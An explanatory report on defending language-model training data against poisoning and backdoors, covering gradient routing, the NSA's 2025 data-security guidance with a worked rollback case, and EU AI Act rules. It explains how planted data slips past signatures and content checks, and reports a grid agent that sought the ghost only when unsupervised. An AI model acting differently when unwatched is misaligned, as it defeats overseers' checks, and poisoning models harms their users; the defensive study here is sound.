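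A poisoned document with a trusted label would do as much damage, even late in training. The model would process it with the quarantined weights set to zero, so the shared weight would receive the whole update. A mistaken "trusted" label is therefore worse than no label, and developers should probably leave doubtful sources unlabelled. In a test on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues marked only 10% of the non-biology text as safe and left the rest unlabelled.

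### What masking costs

The goal of the Wikipedia test was to remove knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, from a model with 254 million parameters. Masking removed more of it than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking slowed learning on everything else by 5% to 6%, measured in computation. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million after a leading method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

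The loss in performance seems to grow with the amount of quarantined text. With roughly half the children's stories in Spanish, the masked model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model stopped at 80% of its training. Cloud and colleagues found that performance on the remaining data worsened in proportion to the amount of data they routed. Quarantining all general Common Crawl pages, which make up most of Olmo 3's tokens, would go far beyond either experiment. Deleting the quarantined weights would also leave a model close to one trained only on the other sources, with the weaknesses that the Comma models showed.

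The method makes more sense for a small, doubtful part of the data. Masks can apply to individual tokens, so the reader's comment could go into quarantine while the article around it trained the shared weights. In the toy batch with the encyclopedia article, the code, the newspaper report and the comment, the update would split in two:

new shared weights = old shared weights − η × (0.5 g_article + 0.3 g_code + 0.175 g_report)

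new quarantined weights = old quarantined weights − η × 0.025 g_comment

If the extractor marked which tokens belong to comments, the developer could keep their informal language for ordinary chat and still have a version of the model without the comments' influence.

### Tests against deliberate interference

Neither Cloud and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues planted poisoned data in these experiments. Labels were missing at random or because of a topic classifier's ordinary errors, whereas an attacker would look for whatever the classifier misses. The models were also tiny by current standards, although *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a related method closely matches the results of data filtering as models grow. That method produces the equivalent of many differently filtered models in a single training run.

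One experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closer to an adversarial setting. They trained a simple agent to move around a grid towards a diamond and away from a ghost. A supervisor could check only some of its choices, and the agent could see which squares the supervisor would check. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when the supervisor was checking and to head for it when it was closer than the diamond and nobody was checking. With routing, the two behaviours developed in different modules, and the team could switch off the module that sought the ghost. At 5% supervision, the routed agent did about as well as agents trained without routing with six times as much supervision.

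*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies this approach to language models of 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. It routes the unwanted learning into small add-on modules and keeps the pretrained model frozen. The monitors that supply the labels have systematic blind spots rather than random errors, which more realistically represents what an attacker would exploit.

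*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a similar idea tried against actual backdoors, a "honeypot" module that absorbs a backdoor during fine-tuning while the rest of the network learns the intended task. The module substantially reduced the success rate of attacks triggered by particular words, sentences, writing styles or sentence structures. This is the most direct evidence that a separate module can contain the effects of poisoned data, but it covers only fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and the model has already learned the language.

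User feedback would be a natural next test for these methods. A developer could train an add-on module on users' votes and keep the rest of the model frozen, much as Shi and colleagues do for each data owner. If the developer discovered a hostile account after ten days, it could delete the module and rebuild it without that account's votes instead of rolling back the whole model. But a single module for all users would still mix honest and hostile votes, and users would keep getting poisoned answers until someone noticed them.

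## The 2025 government guidance on data security

A developer can delete a poisoned module or discard a hostile user's votes only if somebody recorded where the data came from. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025), which gives advice on keeping such records and protecting the data itself. The NSA wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies aimed it mainly at organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, not at the companies that build the largest models.

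### The checks in order

The first step is to choose sources. The NSA advises using only authoritative ones where possible, and logging where each piece of data came from and the path it takes through the system.

When a dataset arrives, the agencies want developers to check its hash against the supplier's, look for malicious or inaccurate material, and sign the dataset.

A signature protects a file better than a hash alone, because anyone can compute a hash. An attacker who replaces both a file and its published hash leaves no mismatch to find. To sign a file, a person combines its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file, and a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a named person or organisation. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having whoever changes it sign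 the new version. The recommendation applies to data for pretraining, fine-tuning and human feedback.

Signing files helps little if everyone on the staff can edit them, so the agencies also recommend access controls. They advise classifying data by sensitivity and generally giving a model's output the same classification as its input. These classifications protect confidentiality, so a developer who also wants integrity in Biba's sense has to add a second label for how far to trust each source.

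The NSA also recommends an append-only log, to which people can add entries but whose old entries they can't alter. If someone permanently crops an image, for example, the new version gets its own entry. A common design includes in each entry a hash of the one before:

hash of entry n = H(record n, hash of entry n − 1)

In a hash chain, changing one record changes the hash of its entry and of every later entry. Someone with enough access could still rewrite the whole chain, so a person outside the team should hold a signed copy of the latest hash. For web text, logging each filtering program with the hashes of its input and output would be more practical than logging billions of documents one by one.

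The last check comes when a training run opens the database. The NSA advises verifying the database's certificate every time and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database. This removes most of the delay between checking data and using it, and it takes little compute. At 840 tokens per document and four bytes per token, Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents come to about 33 terabytes, which one processor core could hash in nine hours at a gigabyte per second. But a run can last 47 days, which leaves time for someone to change a file after the check. It would be safer for the software to hash each file again as it loads it.

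### Three stores

The agencies don't say how to arrange the storage. A common layout has three areas with different permissions.

| Store | What it holds | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Files exactly as they arrived | The download program | Checking programs |
| Quarantine | Copies awaiting checks, and updates that failed them | Checking programs and investigators | Checking programs and investigators |
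| Approved | Signed, numbered versions | The promotion program | Training jobs |

A reasonable rule is to promote a version to the approved store only when its hashes match the supplier's signed list, its origin is recorded, it has passed the content checks, and someone who didn't prepare it has signed it. Nobody edits an approved version. A correction becomes a new version and goes through the same checks.

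Training jobs can read only the approved store, as Biba's strict policy requires. Data can move up a level only through promotion, so promotion is the trust boundary. An attacker who controls the promotion program or steals a signing key can get anything into training.

The quarantine area conflicts with the NSA's advice that suspicious data should not be stored. Keeping the data seems more useful, because investigators can study it and engineers can test their filters on real poisoned data, which is hard to obtain. A cautious developer could delete the text after the investigation and keep only the hashes, to recognise the same file if it arrives again.

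### One update, a failed check and a rollback

Suppose a company that makes an assistant for doctors buys medical articles from a supplier and has approved seven versions of the collection. Version 8 adds 40,000 articles and comes with a signed list of their hashes. The download program puts the files in the raw store and logs the sender and the time. The checking program then finds that 212 articles don't match their hashes on the list.

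The company holds the whole update in quarantine, including the 39,788 articles that match, because it doesn't yet know what went wrong. The supplier explains that its staff corrected typing errors in 209 articles after signing the list, but it can't account for the other three. The supplier drops those three and sends version 9, with 39,997 articles and a new list. This time every hash matches. An engineer who had no part in preparing the update reads 300 articles picked at random, finds nothing wrong and signs. The company fine-tunes its model on version 9, and the training job logs which version it used.

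Six weeks later, the supplier reports that an intruder had used an employee's account to plant 50 of the articles before anyone signed the list. The hashes matched because the list included the planted articles. The chance that the engineer's sample contained even one of them was

1 − (1 − 50/39,997)^300 ≈ 31%

The company withdraws its approval of version 9 and points its training jobs back to version 7, which takes minutes. The log shows that one model trained on version 9, so the company doesn't have to guess which models were affected. It takes that model out of service, returns to the weights from before fine-tuning, and trains again on a version without the 50 articles.

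### What signatures and records can't do

In this example the signature worked properly and the poisoned data still got through. A valid signature proves that whoever held the key approved exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the files are sound, and if someone has stolen the key, it doesn't prove who approved them either. The NSA similarly notes that content credentials, which are signed records of a picture or document's origin and edits, can't establish on their own whether the content is true.

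That leaves content checks to find planted text, and they are much weaker. Draganov and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning a poisoned dataset, including versions in which the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted, and found that the poison could survive. INSS, an Israeli security think tank, argues that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning, and treats provenance as one of several layers.

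Some of the agencies' advice on content looks weak given later research. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, and note that this can't help a model that has already finished training. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made almost no difference to their backdoors, and Clarke and colleagues have since shown that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger.

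The NSA also gives a rule of thumb for telling an attack from drift, the loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the training data. Gradual change suggests drift, and abrupt change suggests an attacker. This works only for some attacks. The taxonomy of attacks that NIST, the US standards institute, updated in March 2025 separates poisoning that degrades a model generally from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect only chosen inputs. The study of command-line agents found that a backdoor may not show until someone uses the trigger.

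Records have a different limit. They can show which models trained on a bad source, but they can't take its influence out of the weights. Repeating a small fine-tuning job is affordable, but repeating pretraining may not be. Copies of the model saved earlier in the run help less than one might expect, because shuffling spreads every source over the whole run. If 250 planted documents are scattered at random through 47 days of training, the first one turns up on average after

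47 days ÷ 251 ≈ 4.5 hours

Nearly every saved copy of the model was therefore trained on some of the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their backdoor, so a developer could risk restarting from a copy saved around day 18, when the model would have been trained on about 96 of the 250. That preserves less than 40% of the run, and other attacks may need fewer documents.

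A developer could keep more clean copies of the model by training on the riskiest sources last. But text seen late in training seems to have an outsized effect, so this order would make an attack more likely to work as well as easier to recover from.

### Advice for three kinds of web data

The agencies give separate advice on three kinds of web dataset. The NSA uses "curated dataset" to mean a list of web addresses that a maintainer has put together, such as LAION-2B, whether or not the items were selected for quality. Maintainers should publish a hash for every item and users should check it, which stops split-view poisoning, though it also discards many harmless images. Maintainers should also periodically download the items on their own lists again, check whatever has changed, and remove or flag the doubtful ones. For LAION-400M, this would have meant checking some 183 million changed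 images by August 2022, a huge job for a non-profit.

Collected datasets are snapshots of sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia. The NSA and the other agencies repeat Carlini and colleagues' proposals to copy articles in random order and to hold edits until someone has reviewed them. Until these measures are in place, they say, users should take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, though they don't name such a party.

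The agencies consider hand-picked lists of trusted domains ad hoc and insufficient for crawled datasets such as Common Crawl. They prefer Carlini and colleagues' idea of accepting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. They advise organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid crawled data until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

The NSA doesn't really expect companies that build large models to give up crawled data, which would mean losing most of their training text. It asks them to make every effort to filter out bad data, but accepts that it is "currently impractical" to prescribe exact methods for the whole web. The guidance's main audience can follow the stricter advice more easily. A power company adapting a model to its own records, for example, rarely needs a web crawl, although the developer of the original model almost certainly used one.

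### What suppliers should vouch for

The agencies try to deal with inherited data through assurances. The NSA says organisations should strongly consider requiring anyone who supplies them with a dataset or model to formally certify that it is free from known compromised data. Developers of models that others build on should give assurances about their sources and, ideally, test results showing how well their filters work. Customers should track the training data behind each model in the chain and be cautious about using a model without such assurances.

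The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a developer could sign it in good faith even if its pretraining data contained an undiscovered backdoor. Test results would be more informative, although they also cover only known poison. The certificate is probably most useful after an incident, because a supplier who has had to certify its sources is more likely to have records of them.

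The NSA also wants organisations to retest a model whenever they add new data or user feedback, and to protect that feedback as carefully as any other training data. A service like Cursor's, which can release a new version every five hours, would have to fully automate these tests.

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers some of the same topics and is legally binding. Its strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

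The amended *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data with practices that cover how they collected it and where it came from. The data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Apart from the rule on origin, these requirements concern quality, and a dataset could meet them even if outsiders could write to it.

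Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to attacks on pre-trained components, which the Act calls model poisoning. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The Act leaves the choice of techniques open, so a provider could meet Article 15 with the NSA's measures or with others.

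The technical standards that were supposed to fill in the details are late, which is one reason the EU postponed both articles in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). As of December 2026, only one of the three provisions is in force, the duty under *Article 53* to publish a summary of the training data.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training data (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
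| The same | Providers of general-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| Data governance and protection from poisoning (Articles 10 and 15) | High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the last two dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

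Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of open-source models, must publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must name the large public datasets they used, describe their crawlers and the crawling period, and state whether they trained on user data. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The fine for not publishing can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

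The Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, so it would give a security team only limited help. The team could learn, for example, that a model was trained on user conversations, and ask how the developer checked them. But the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) doesn't require the exact mix of sources, which would show how heavily the model relied on each. A small site set up by an attacker could easily fall outside the top 10% of domains, and if an attacker planted a comment on a newspaper's site, the summary would show only the newspaper's domain.

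Under Article 53, providers must also give more detailed documentation to companies that build on their models, but most open-source models are exempt. So a hospital that fine-tunes an open model may have only the public summary when it considers whether the pretraining data was poisoned.

### How many developers do this

There seems to be no survey of how many developers hash, sign or log their training data. The closest evidence is about whether they disclose their sources.

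In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five public summaries to assess for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). In August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which release, and none listed the websites Common Crawl had crawled. A security team therefore couldn't check whether a particular poisoned page was in the data.

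Later that month, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and the group believes 46 models still need one. The tracker gives the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most other large companies get similar grades. The best grades go to smaller projects that publish much of their data, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

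Disclosure is rarer still among models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models there have metadata that lists their training datasets, and 29.6% have metadata that lists the model they started from. Many of these uploads are probably experiments that nobody else uses, since fewer than 8% have at least one like. But among 3,338 datasets the study examined more closely, more than a third had no description file.

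Signing has been part of programmers' standard tools for years, but *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on only 33% of 869,437 changes to popular software projects. Fewer than 20% of the contributors had ever signed a change correctly, and the share was highest in security projects. Most dataset maintainers in Carlini and colleagues' study had not published hashes until the team contacted them, so the share of training data that is signed is probably well below a third.
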